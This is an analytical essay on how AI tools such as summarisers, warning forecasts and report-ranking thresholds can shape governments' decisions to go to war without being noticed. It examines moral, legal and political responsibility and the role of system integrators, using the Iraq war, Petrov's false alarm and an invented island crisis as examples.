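# Hidden AI in decisions to use force: who is responsible, and how its role can be made visible

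## Decisions to go to war and what it means to be responsible for them

A resort-to-force decision is a state's decision whether and when to begin a war, or another armed action, against another state or group. Leaders base these decisions on forecasts, summaries and advice that other people prepare. Some of that preparation already involves artificial intelligence (AI), which intelligence services use to collect and analyse information. Much of this AI is machine learning, software that finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data and applies them to new cases. Often nobody, including its makers, can reconstruct why it produced a particular output, a property researchers call opacity.

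Suppose a government starts a war because software produced a false warning. The software cannot be held responsible for the deaths, and the people involved may have plausible excuses. An analyst may not have known how the program worked, its developers may have had no say in how the government used its output, and the minister in charge may never have heard that a program was involved. If investigators do not know about the program either, they may search for a human error that nobody made. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how valid such excuses are, and the answer depends on who takes part in the decision and what kind of responsibility is at issue.

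### Who decides, and under what law

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) says that civilian leaders usually decide whether to go to war, with military personnel, intelligence analysts, legal advisers and institutions of democratic control also taking part. Britain's entry into the Iraq war in March 2003 is a well-documented example. Intelligence officials assessed what weapons Iraq held. Military planners told ministers what forces Britain could send and how soon. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, advised on whether an invasion would be lawful. Prime Minister Tony Blair and his cabinet decided to go ahead, and the House of Commons voted in favour on 18 March.

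The legislature's role in decisions to go to war varies widely between countries. The German government needs the Bundestag's consent before it sends armed forces into combat abroad, but American presidents have repeatedly ordered strikes without a prior vote in Congress. The US president also has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons.

Most of these people work from someone else's summary. An analyst reads intercepted messages and satellite images, a senior analyst reads the analyst's report, and the minister may see a single page. AI could do some of the work at each of these levels. Müller and colleagues give the example of detecting enemy vehicles in an image, a low-level task that junior staff would otherwise do. At a middle level, software could look for patterns in an enemy's movements or communications. At the highest level, it could do the work of senior analysts, using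 a broad range of data to set out probable scenarios and perhaps recommend courses of action.

Lawyers call the rules on when a state may go to war, together with the older ethical tradition behind them, *jus ad bellum*. The Charter of the United Nations (1945) forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, with two exceptions. A state may defend itself, or help another state defend itself, against an armed attack, and the UN Security Council may authorise force to maintain or restore international peace. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the right of self-defence covers an imminent attack.

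Under either reading, legality can depend on a factual judgement about what an adversary has done or is about to do. Machine learning could improve predictions of an adversary's actions, but mistakes in such predictions are the hardest to prove. Müller and colleagues contrast these predictions with secret codes. A navy can find out that its code has been broken because the enemy acts on the messages it intercepts. But a government that strikes first because software classified troop movements as preparation for an attack may never learn whether the attack would have come.

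Once a war is under way, a different body of law, international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight, including whom they may attack and how much care they must take to protect civilians. The best-known military uses of AI fall under this law. Küsters and Conradie write in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* that AI systems in military workflows in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran already contribute to lethal outcomes. Such cases help show how soldiers treat a machine's recommendations under pressure. They are weaker evidence about cabinets, which decide rarely, usually with more advisers in the room, and must settle whether the war is justified at all, which a targeting officer does not have to do. Decisions to go to war can be hard to separate in practice from decisions about how to fight. When a state already at war bombs the territory of a country that has so far stayed out, it is newly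 resorting to force against that country, whatever its own staff call the strike.

### Two routes for AI

In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish two general ways AI could enter a decision about whether to resort to force. In one, AI is a decision-support system, which is software that supplies forecasts, summaries, options or recommendations to the people who make the final decision. For example, a program might estimate how a rival would respond to a blockade and rank the government's options accordingly.

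The other is automated self-defence, in which a state allows a system to detect an attack and respond with force without a human decision each time. Erskine and Miller mention automated responses to cyber attacks, and encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that escalate although neither government wanted them to. In one scenario, which they take from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, a clash between underwater vehicles leads to war partly because an autonomous system cannot interpret a warning shot. The human decision in such a case came earlier, when somebody, perhaps years before and with no particular enemy in mind, chose to deploy the system and set the conditions for its response.

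Military writers describe the human role in these arrangements in terms of a "loop". A human is *in the loop* when the system can act only if a person initiates the action. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the system works without supervision once someone has set it up. Governments have been most willing to make commitments about nuclear weapons. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged to maintain human control over nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle. These pledges address automated launch but still allow decision support, so a president who gives the order in person may rely on an assessment that came largely from software.

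According to Erskine and Miller, AI currently contributes to decisions on war indirectly, by helping to collect and analyse intelligence that later reaches decision-makers. They also point to reported tests of software for predicting an adversary's attacks. They call more direct contributions "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that their proposal remains speculative. They argue from the spread of AI through courts, hospitals and aviation, states' fear of falling behind their rivals, and technology companies' recent agreements to supply defence agencies. These are good reasons to expect more direct contributions, but Erskine and Miller cite no recorded case of a government going to war on a machine's recommendation.

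### Four kinds of responsibility

A person can be "responsible" for an outcome in several different senses, and arguments about AI and war go wrong when the sense changes partway through.

Causal responsibility is the most basic kind. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches that had not happened, because sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on its satellites as the flare of rockets. The sunlight and the satellites caused the alarm, but nobody blames them. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false, and people have since praised him. In praising him they hold him morally responsible, because moral responsibility covers credit as well as blame. On the usual view, people are morally responsible only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had enough control to act otherwise. Petrov had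 reasons to distrust the system, and he could choose what to report.

Legal responsibility depends on the conditions a rule sets, which may have little to do with anyone's state of mind. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken the ban on force in its actions against Nicaragua and owed reparation. The judgment was against the state and did not convict any official. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (Boutin, 2022) examines when a state bears this kind of responsibility for violations of international law involving military AI. Separate, narrower rules allow individual leaders to be tried for starting a war.

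Political responsibility is an office-holder's duty to answer to a parliament or to voters, and to leave office if necessary. Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, resigned in April 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, because the government had failed to foresee the attack. An official review under Lord Franks later found no ground for blaming the government for Argentina's decision to invade. By the review's account, Carrington had taken political responsibility for a failure that did not make him or his colleagues culpable for the war.

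A state could owe reparation for an unlawful war, and a minister could lose office over it, even if no individual deserved moral blame. Anyone who claims that AI leaves "nobody responsible" has to specify which of these kinds of responsibility is missing.

Ex ante responsibility consists of duties assigned to named people before a decision. The British Attorney General, for example, advises ministers on whether a planned war would be legal, and a rule could similarly require a particular officer to check every software-generated warning before it goes to the defence minister. Ex post responsibility means answering for a decision afterwards. *Conceptualizing responsibility in world politics* (2024), an article in the journal *International Theory*, calls this "retrospective responsibility". The Iraq Inquiry under John Chilcot is an example. It concluded in 2016 that the government had presented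 its judgements about Iraq's weapons with a certainty that was not justified. Such an inquiry has to rely on what officials wrote down and remember, so if a program contributed a judgement and no document mentions it, people may answer for the wrong thing.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when someone should answer for a harm but no one meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. Philosophers have discussed such gaps since the early 2000s in connection with machines that learn, because these machines may do things their makers did not intend and could not have predicted. The discussion is mainly about moral responsibility.

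Mitja Sienknecht, a researcher at the European University Viadrina in Germany, applied the idea to decisions on war. In a conference abstract, *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), she called it ethically unacceptable that lethal violence could occur with no responsible subject to blame for wrongdoing. In a later article, *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, she argued that AI systems are not moral agents, and that opacity and the "problem of many hands" prevent anyone from attributing a machine's decision to a single individual. The second term refers to the difficulty of finding one responsible person when many contributed to an outcome. She called the result a sociotechnical responsibility gap because the opaque machine and the people and offices around it jointly produce it.

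An invented case makes the "jointly" clearer. A program rates a neighbour's military exercise as probable cover for an invasion. The analyst who receives the rating cannot check it and passes it on with a caveat. Her superior condenses twelve such reports into two pages and drops the caveat. Planners draw up options assuming that an attack is coming, the legal adviser assesses those options on the same assumption, and the prime minister orders a first strike. The neighbour had not been planning to invade. Large organisations produced failures like this long before AI, and an investigator could often trace them to the person who misread the evidence or dropped the warning. Here the investigator may find the superior who dropped the caveat, but the misreading occurred in a program, and nobody can recover how it reached its rating. Each person downstream can also say, perhaps truthfully, that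 they had no reason to doubt the rating.

The software in this story adds a faulty input, and its rating also influences what everyone else focuses on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a search engine, which influences what its users see by putting information in a particular order. Knowledge is one of the conditions of moral responsibility, and technology of this kind affects what people know when they act.

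Whether the gap exists is a separate question from whether it would be intolerable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a book on the ethics and philosophy of AI, argues that autonomous AI causes no such gap. Sienknecht proposes to fill the gap with what she calls proxy responsibility, in which a person takes responsibility for the decisions of a machine that cannot itself be responsible.

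### The Australian project behind the idea

Sienknecht developed her proposal as part of *Anticipating the Future of War*, a research project at the Australian National University (ANU). Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics there, led the project from 2022 to 2025 with funding from the Australian Department of Defence. The project's submission to the UN Secretary-General, Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, lists 22 researchers, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers and mathematicians. They met for workshops in Canberra in June 2023 and July 2024, and the second time they also discussed their recommendations with Australian officials. The submission is a shorter version of ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making Policy Report* (2025), which was written for the department.

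The project produced two collections of articles. The *Australian Journal of International Affairs* published one in 2024, with an introduction by Erskine and Miller (2024), *AI and the Decision to Go to War*. *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* published the other, which includes Sienknecht's article and has an introduction dated January 2026.

Erskine and Miller organised both collections around four "complications" that they expect AI to bring. One is the displacement of human judgement. When states try to deter one another, they assume that the other side deliberates, feels fear and understands signals. A machine that does none of this may escalate a crisis that people would have allowed to subside. Another complication is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, which may also weaken the expertise that checking requires. A third is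 opacity. Other states and a government's own citizens expect reasons for a war, and a government that relied on a black box may be unable to give them.

The remaining complication is organisational. AI could disrupt chains of command or worsen the faults a bureaucracy already has. Erskine and Miller point to the 18 agencies of the American intelligence community, whose rivalries are notorious. If each agency runs its own AI system, a president in a crisis could receive several conflicting machine-generated assessments, or a single compromise between them whose origins are hard to see. They place Sienknecht's article under this complication rather than under opacity, which fits her argument. Even if a program's output could be fully explained, investigators would still have to sort out the roles of the many people who had handled it.

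## How AI enters a war decision without being noticed

People who handle a program's output may not know that a program produced it. Suppose a government wants to know whether a rival navy is about to seize a disputed island. The evidence begins as thousands of intercepted messages, satellite pictures and news reports. Weeks later it reaches the prime minister as half a page, and some of that half-page reaches parliament. AI could do part of the work at every step without leaving any sign of it in the documents people receive.

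### Collecting and sorting reports

Intelligence services gather far more than their analysts can read, so software helps them choose what to read first. It translates messages, picks out ships in satellite images and ranks incoming items by likely importance. *US intelligence agencies’ embrace of generative AI* (2024), an Associated Press report in The Star, quotes Linda Weissgold, who retired in 2023 as the CIA's deputy director of analysis. In her time the agency used AI for translation and to alert analysts outside working hours to potentially important developments. Because a description of the event would have been classified, the alert only told the analyst to come in and look.

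The analyst on the island desk sees a queue of translated messages. She probably knows that software translated and ranked them, but she does not see the messages it ranked too low to reach her. Suppose the software puts forty messages about cancelled naval leave at the top and ranks a routine complaint about fuel shortages too low for her to see, although the shortages would make a landing unlikely. Her assessment will then lean towards predicting an attack, even though every document she cites is genuine. An investigator who later checks her citations will not find the error, because the fuel complaint is not among them.

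### Analysis and drafting

By May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a generative AI tool built by the CIA. Generative AI produces new text or images on request. Osiris wrote annotated summaries of publicly or commercially available material and answered analysts' follow-up questions through a chatbot. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, compared such models to a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but also of bias and invention. He said analysts had to be able to mark with absolute certainty where information came from. The models have since improved. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), leading systems could by May 2026 synthesise and query large bodies of text and help users plan multi-step operations, though their performance remained uneven.

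The island analyst might ask a tool like this to summarise sixty reports on the rival navy, then edit the summary and send it to her superior under her own name. He receives an ordinary paper with footnotes. He cannot tell which sentences a model wrote, or whether she opened the reports or relied on the summary. He does not see her request either, though its wording can affect the summary a great deal. "Summarise the evidence that the fleet is preparing to land" and "What is the fleet doing?" may produce different summaries of the same reports.

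British intelligence assessments use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 75 per cent, so a reader can assume that somebody weighed the evidence to reach that range. A language model can produce the word "likely" because it suits the sentence. If an analyst leaves it in, her superior will read it as a judgement of probability that she may never have made.

Jack Shanahan is a retired American general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he warned that generative AI used for other purposes may shape broader assessments that feed into nuclear planning, "sometimes without explicit attribution". Leaders could then be unaware that AI had influenced their picture of events. He wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever an assessment that supports nuclear options has drawn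 on generative AI. He bases his warning on his knowledge of how such assessments are passed along, and does not describe a particular case.

### Warning forecasts

Some software estimates whether an attack will come. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed these systems in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, written for an American and a British research institute, and interviewed officials, academics and companies. They found that some models score a country's risk of instability up to two years ahead. Others forecast the result of an expected event, such as an election, over weeks or months. A third group predicts where something will happen, usually within a week or less, and companies have applied these models to small areas such as the Taiwan Strait.

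None of them could reliably predict the outbreak of a conflict. Wars are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from, and nobody has recorded those cases consistently. Cyclones are easier to forecast because they are an extension of ordinary storms, about which forecasters have a great deal of data. A war may also depend on one leader's impulse, which even good secret intelligence may fail to reveal. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that AI could help analysts track how dangerous a situation had become, even if it could not predict when war would start. The models have improved since that judgement in April 2025, but they still lack consistent records of past wars to learn from.

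The defence ministry's warning officer might receive a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of an armed incident near the island within six months. In the next document, this could become "a significant risk of conflict". The new wording omits the time limit and makes it hard to distinguish a collision between patrol boats from a landing. The later reader also doesn't learn how often the model has raised false alarms. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that combining several models makes this problem worse, because each layer hides more of the assumptions underneath. They found that people still did most warning work in 2025 and used AI tools only for particular purposes. They considered this an advantage in one respect, because a human assessment is easy to explain and has a clear chain of accountability.

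### Options and cost estimates

Once a government takes a warning seriously, planners work out what it could do. War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, describes six planners at the American army's European headquarters in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They rushed to develop options for positioning forces along NATO's eastern flank, because their commander wanted to reassure allies and deter an attack on NATO territory. A team that small and short of time would have good reason to let software produce first drafts. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, examines the use of AI in this kind of planning, including COA-GPT, an experimental system in which a language model drafts courses of action. The article's stated aim is for AI to enhance human decisions,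 not replace them.

In the island case, a program might generate twenty ways of responding and estimate the casualties for each. Planners pass three to the minister, who compares them, perhaps very carefully, without knowing that seventeen others existed or why they were dropped. Each casualty figure also depends on a guess about how the rival would react. If the program assumed that the rival would withdraw after losing two ships, the minister sees a low number with no mention of that assumption.

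There is some evidence that models make such assumptions. The National Security Institute at George Mason University used commercial AI models to play Russia in a wargame about defending the Arctic. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the institute's report, says the models tended to behave like highly rational states, even after the designers had given them a simple scheme of Russian priorities and institutional pressures. In some circumstances, this could leave out a leader's psychology, the regime's own incentives and political volatility. A cost estimate based on such a model could therefore understate the danger that an opponent escalates against its own interests. The finding comes from a wargame, and more elaborate models of an adversary might do better.

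### The brief to the leader

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh gave technology and regional experts a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan and an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts, who knew the recommendations came from AI, immediately wanted to know more about the system. They needed to understand why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the human specialists in the room.

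This was a single workshop about a hypothetical assistant, but it suggests what a leader loses when the AI is hidden. The experts asked their questions because they knew there was a system to ask about. If the same recommendation had come as a page from the defence staff, they would have questioned the staff, who might not have known the answers. Making the AI visible would not solve everything. One participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and people may hesitate to contradict either.

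The prime minister in the island case reads that the navy "is likely to land within weeks" and that a limited strike on its transport ships carries "acceptable risk". Several people have rewritten the text by now, and some may have had a motive for leaving out any mention of the software. Weissgold told the Associated Press that she doubted any president would accept an intelligence assessment justified by "the black box just told me so". An official who agrees with her has reason to look for other arguments to support a conclusion that began with the software. Those arguments may be sound, but the prime minister will hear them without learning that they were found after the software had produced the conclusion.

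### The case made to the legislature

A legislature usually receives less than the leader does, because the government removes secret material before publishing its case. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier that said Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. Members of Parliament saw the claim backed by the authority of the intelligence services, but were not told that it came from a single line of reporting or that it referred to short-range battlefield weapons. Later inquiries could find this out because officials knew the claim's source.

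If AI had contributed to such a claim, the minister presenting it might not know. A member of parliament could ask whether the government had used AI in its assessment, and the minister could answer "no" in good faith after checking a brief that did not mention it. The wrong answer would then enter the parliamentary record, where a later inquiry might take it as evidence that no AI was used.

AI can also affect a legislature from outside the government. Chivvis and Kavanagh imagined a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. They thought it could immediately pressure congressional leaders to demand a tougher American response, and that proof of the forgery might come too late to calm the public. In that case the government might know more about the AI than the legislature, but have little time to persuade anyone.

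### Why the AI's part disappears

In the island case, the AI's role can go unnoticed without anyone lying. Governments issue assessments under the name of the analyst, committee or agency that vouches for them, and that name has never shown who wrote each sentence. This matters less with a human ghostwriter, because an investigator can find the writer and ask what a phrase was based on. A language model can generate an explanation if asked later, but that explanation may not match how it produced the original sentence.

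AI's role in writing up evidence for an American operation against fentanyl traffickers stayed out of public view for five years. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency worked with a Silicon Valley company, Rhombus Power, on the operation, called Sable Spear. The AI found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people involved in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts had found alone. Officials told the public about this success, but it was not until 2024 that an Associated Press report in The Star revealed that generative AI had also written summaries of evidence for potential criminal cases.

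General office tools are harder to notice because nobody buys them for decisions about war. An official may use one assistant to shorten a travel policy in the morning and a threat assessment in the afternoon. If a ministry requires special approval for "AI used in decisions on force", an office assistant may never come up for approval. Similarly, Erskine and Miller argue that governments do not readily regard decision-support systems as a threat that needs international regulation, because these systems have civilian as well as strategic uses and do not fire weapons.

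Vendors can also add AI to a product an agency already uses. Officials who approved the product earlier may not know that they now have an AI system. Recorded Future, for example, sells a platform that collects intelligence from open sources. *Using Generative AI to Expedite Time to Intelligence*, one of the company's marketing documents, promotes a feature that answers written requests, such as a request for a city-by-city report on the past day's military activity in Ukraine. The company advertises that the answers cite their sources, which helps the analyst who makes the request. But if the analyst copies the text and its footnotes into a new paper, the footnotes lead later readers to news reports without showing that software summarised them.

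Even inside the government, someone allowed to read an assessment may not be allowed to know how the agency produced it. Mulchandani would not tell the Associated Press which companies supplied the models behind Osiris, or whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks. Rhombus does not name its government customers. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an adversary who knew which model an agency relied on could try to corrupt it or feed it misleading material. But it also keeps legislators and other agencies from learning where AI is used, a problem Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box".

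### Two reports that share one model

Agencies may also rely on the same AI model without realising they share it. This can mislead a leader even if every report is honest and reasonable, and a small calculation shows by how much.

Suppose that before any reports arrive, the prime minister reasonably puts the probability of an attack on the island at 10 per cent. Two agencies then each report that an attack is coming. Assume that each agency is four times as likely to issue such a warning when an attack is coming as when none is. How far each report should change her mind depends on this number, called the likelihood ratio.

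The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

- One report: 1 × 4 = 4, so the odds are 4 to 9 and the probability is 4/13, or about 31 per cent.
- Two independent reports: 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, so the odds are 16 to 9 and the probability is 16/25, or 64 per cent.

Now suppose that both agencies gave the same material to the same model and passed on its answer. The second report will then match the first whether or not an attack is coming. Its likelihood ratio, given the first report, is therefore 1, so the probability stays at about 31 per cent.

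The two figures could lead to opposite decisions. A prime minister who would strike first only if an attack were more likely than not would strike at 64 per cent and wait at 31. If she cannot see whether the reports share a source, she cannot tell which figure is right, and studying the two texts more closely may not help. A third report of the same strength could make her error larger. She would reach 88 per cent if she treated all three as independent, but if they were all copies of one output, the correct figure would still be 31.

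Real cases will often fall in between. One agency might use the model's summary but add an intercepted message of its own. If that gave the second report a ratio of 2 once the first was known, the odds would be 8 to 9 and the probability about 47 per cent. The prime minister therefore needs to know not only whether both agencies used AI, but also which model each used, what they gave it and what their own staff added.

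Intelligence services knew long before they had AI that many reports can rest on a single source. Before the Iraq war, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories depended mainly on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. American military intelligence circulated close to a hundred reports based on him. Anyone who counted each report as separate evidence would have greatly overestimated the evidence, but the source notes at least let analysts trace the reports to one man.

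A list of source documents does not show whether two agencies used the same model. They could give one model entirely different documents, and it could misread a naval term the same way both times. Their reports would then contain the same mistake even though their footnotes had no sources in common. The tools' names may not reveal a shared model either. Osiris draws on several commercial models, so two analysts who both use it may be relying on different ones, while two agencies with differently named products may be relying on the same one. How often American agencies share a model in this way is not public.

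### What is on record

The best-known AI forecasting tool is Raven Sentry, which the American military used in Afghanistan to predict Taliban attacks. *The Economist* described it in July 2024, nearly three years after the American withdrawal. The United States was already fighting the Taliban, so the forecasts helped soldiers in an existing war and did not bear on whether to start one.

The other standard example comes closer to a decision to go to war. According to the Associated Press, Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80 per cent certainty, for an American government client. The company says that it also warns customers of imminent North Korean missile launches, and that its system draws on more than 5,000 streams of data in 250 languages. But one correct forecast is weak evidence of accuracy, because a company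 that gave an 80 per cent chance to many possible wars would be right about some of them. Judging Rhombus's record would require a full list of its forecasts, including its false alarms. American intelligence agencies were also watching the Russian build-up with alarm by late October 2021, four months before the invasion.

These two examples may come from a single company. Gradient Consulting's *The Economist*, a post recommending the magazine's article, credits Rhombus with building Raven Sentry. Gradient works for Rhombus and has an interest in promoting it. If the credit is accurate, the two cases are weaker evidence of how widely governments use such forecasting than work by two unrelated companies would be.

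Agreements with the large AI developers came later. Erskine and Miller list three from the end of 2024:

- In November, Anthropic joined the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Palantir promised better intelligence analysis and help for officials in making decisions.
- In the same month, Meta made its Llama models available to American defence and security agencies through partner companies. One of them, Scale AI, sold a version called Defense Llama for tasks that included planning military and intelligence operations.
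- In December, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a defence technology company, mainly on defence against air attack.

Companies' published policies did not always reflect these arrangements. Meta's policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still prohibited military uses, although Meta allowed its partners to sell adapted versions under looser terms. Someone relying on that policy would have concluded that Llama was not used in war planning. In January 2024, OpenAI had removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on using its models for weapons. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

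In December 2025 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to generative AI. The first product on it was Google's Gemini for Government. The announcement shows that the department wanted a general-purpose model in everyday use. Like the 2024 agreements, it shows which tools officials could use but not which documents they used them for.

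*Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the American military used Claude, a commercial model, in its attack on Iran, even though President Trump had told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. This use is closer to a decision to go to war than the use of a targeting program in a conflict that has gone on for years. The report, which relies on unnamed or unofficial sources, supports the claim that Claude helped staff prepare or carry out the attack. It does not establish that Claude helped the president decide whether to order it.

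Public evidence therefore covers AI that sorts material, drafts summaries, forecasts attacks and, by the *Journal*'s account, supports an operation. It does not yet show the later steps anticipated in the island case, where a cabinet chooses among options that a model generated or a parliament votes on a claim that began as machine text. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), from a Harvard study group, describes systems that could predict the likelihood and outcome of military engagements with extreme precision as hypothetical, but adds that prototypes could already help in wargames. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any state intending to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered indirect effects through neighbouring systems "all but certain".

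### Dependence on technology companies

Private companies own nearly all the general-purpose models in these examples and much of the equipment that runs them. Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, argues that this gives a few companies power over governments' decisions about war. She also examines what the models depend on, including data, computing capacity, communications, energy and skilled workers. By one estimate she cites, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, the rented computers on which many organisations store data and run software.

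Her main example is Australia, where many government agencies depend on the dominant technology companies for data storage, email and office software, and are trying out those companies' AI products. In July 2024 the Australian government and Amazon announced a A$2 billion partnership to store classified military and intelligence information. A local subsidiary of Amazon Web Services will run the service from data centres at secret locations. An Australian prime minister could therefore receive an assessment that officials wrote using one American company's software on another American company's computers.

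Hammond-Errey distinguishes three ways a company could use this position. It could coerce a government by withdrawing a service or threatening to. It could influence policy through its access to officials and its control over information. It could also offer incentives, such as capabilities that the government could not build itself. She thinks smaller states are the most exposed because they have few alternatives.

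Hammond-Errey's strongest evidence comes from Ukraine. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's armed forces and civilians relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and the service suffered disruptions at important moments. SpaceX later signed a contract with the Pentagon to supply it. Hammond-Errey also points to Microsoft, which reportedly blocked the official email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Both cases show that a company's decision can suddenly limit what a public institution can do. But Ukraine was already defending itself and the court does not wage war, so neither case by itself shows that a company could push a government into starting a war or hold it back from one.

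A company could affect an assessment unintentionally by updating its model, which would be harder to notice than the open withdrawal of a service. If the new version rated troop movements as more threatening than the old one did, reports from every office that used it could become more alarming in the same week, and officials might think the rival's behaviour had changed. A government could guard against this by insisting on a fixed version and testing each replacement, but only if it knew which offices were using the model.

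## Developers, integrators and users: who knows and controls what

In the island case, the analyst never saw a complaint about fuel shortages because software had ranked it below the cutoff for items shown to her. Müller and colleagues use the term "integrators" for the people who make choices such as where to set that cutoff. Their job is to fit an AI system into an organisation's existing procedures and to link its developers to its users. The company that trained the model probably did not set the cutoff and may never have heard of the island. The analyst did not set it either, and she did not know the complaint existed.

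### Three groups around one system

Developers, including software engineers, data scientists and interface designers, create the system. Users work with its results. Müller and colleagues include political and military leaders in this group, as well as their legal, intelligence and policy advisers. Integrators work between developers and users as project managers, systems engineers, lawyers or specialists in how people use machines. The same job can appear in more than one group. For example, one lawyer might check that a company may train its model on certain data, and another might later check that a ministry may use the model's output.

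| Group | What it decides | What it knows | What it cannot easily see | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Which data train the model and what counts as a good answer | How they built the model and how it did in tests | Secret material, and the law and politics of a decision on war | The model, its documentation and later updates |
| Integrators | Where the system sits, what data reach it, what appears on screen and when a new version goes in | Something of both the model and the office that uses it | Why the model gave a particular output, and what leaders make of it | A working tool and training for users; users' complaints for developers |
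| Users | What to ask, what to believe and what to do | The political situation, the law and other evidence | The training data, and any reports the system left out | An assessment, an order or a public case for war |

The word "user" covers people in very different positions. An analyst with the software on her screen can at least ask what it does, but a minister reading a summary cannot. An integrator can train the analyst but would have no obvious reason to train the minister.

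Müller and colleagues also drew up ten "pillars" of responsible integration, which are questions ranging from whether to use a system at all, through data, documentation and explanation, to what to do when it fails. In an early version of their article, they rated each group's competence on every pillar. Developers got the lowest rating on five pillars, including whether the system should exist and what its political effects might be. Users got the lowest rating on three, all about interpreting the output, and integrators only on emergencies. These ratings are informed opinion, based on the authors' experience of working with mathematicians and AI experts rather than on a survey of defence ministries.

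### Why people overlook integrators

When an AI system fails, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error", neither of which refers to an integrator. Official documents often use the same two categories. According to Müller and colleagues, NATO's summary of its AI strategy discusses developing and using AI throughout, but mentions integration only in connection with making systems work together. The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, mainly distinguishes providers from deployers. A whole ministry would count as one deployer, so the label would not distinguish the person who configured a program from the analyst who relied on it.

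Integrators are also hard to identify. Some are permanent staff and others are outside consultants, and each branch of the armed forces or intelligence services may have its own. If they do their work well, nobody has a reason to ask who they are. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on harm to civilians in war, warns that the people who create, deploy and maintain decision systems may face little accountability.

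Müller and colleagues support their case with historical examples. In 1942 the Japanese navy kept reusing its code names for places, which helped American codebreakers work out that it was planning to attack Midway. Better training might have prevented this. But almost any mistake people make with a tool could count, in hindsight, as a failure of integration, so the example provides little evidence of how much integrators matter.

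In 2025 senior American officials discussed a coming attack in Yemen on Signal, a public messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist in the group because one official's phone had stored a wrong number after an automatic suggestion. The app's encryption worked as its makers intended, but nobody responsible for considering how the app would behave on an ordinary phone had prepared it for the officials before they started using it.

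Officials can start using a commercial language model in the same way. The vendor that sets its defaults, or an aide who pastes documents into a chat window, makes the choices that an integrator would have made.

### How one setting reaches the minister

Suppose the defence ministry buys a program that sorts reports about the rival navy into signs of a coming landing, signs against one, and irrelevant material. The program also gives each report a confidence score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is that the report was sorted correctly. The score does not measure whether the report is true or important.

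In trials, the analysts complain that they have too much to read, and the head of analysis asks the integrator to halve the queue. The integrator sets a threshold of 0.7, so reports that score lower no longer appear on screen. This halves the queue, and the analysts are pleased.

The program learned from past exercises and invasions, in which preparations for an attack tend to look alike: commanders cancel leave, crews load ships and radios go quiet. The reasons a fleet cannot sail are more varied and might appear in a complaint about fuel, a request for a crane part or a sailor's letter about unpaid wages. The program classifies such reports with less confidence, so it gives them lower scores.

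In one week a hundred relevant reports arrive, of which fifty point towards a landing and fifty point away from one. The threshold affects them as follows:

- At 0.7, the analyst sees 40 of the reports that point towards a landing and 10 of those that point away. Of the 50 reports on her screen, 80 per cent suggest an attack.
- At 0.5, she would see 46 and 34. Of those 80 reports, about 58 per cent would suggest an attack.

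The analyst writes that four-fifths of the week's relevant reports indicate a landing. This is true of the reports she has seen, but with no threshold the figure would be 50 per cent. Her superior shortens her statement to "reporting points strongly towards a landing", and the minister's brief says that a landing is "likely within weeks". The 0.7 threshold does not appear in any of these documents.

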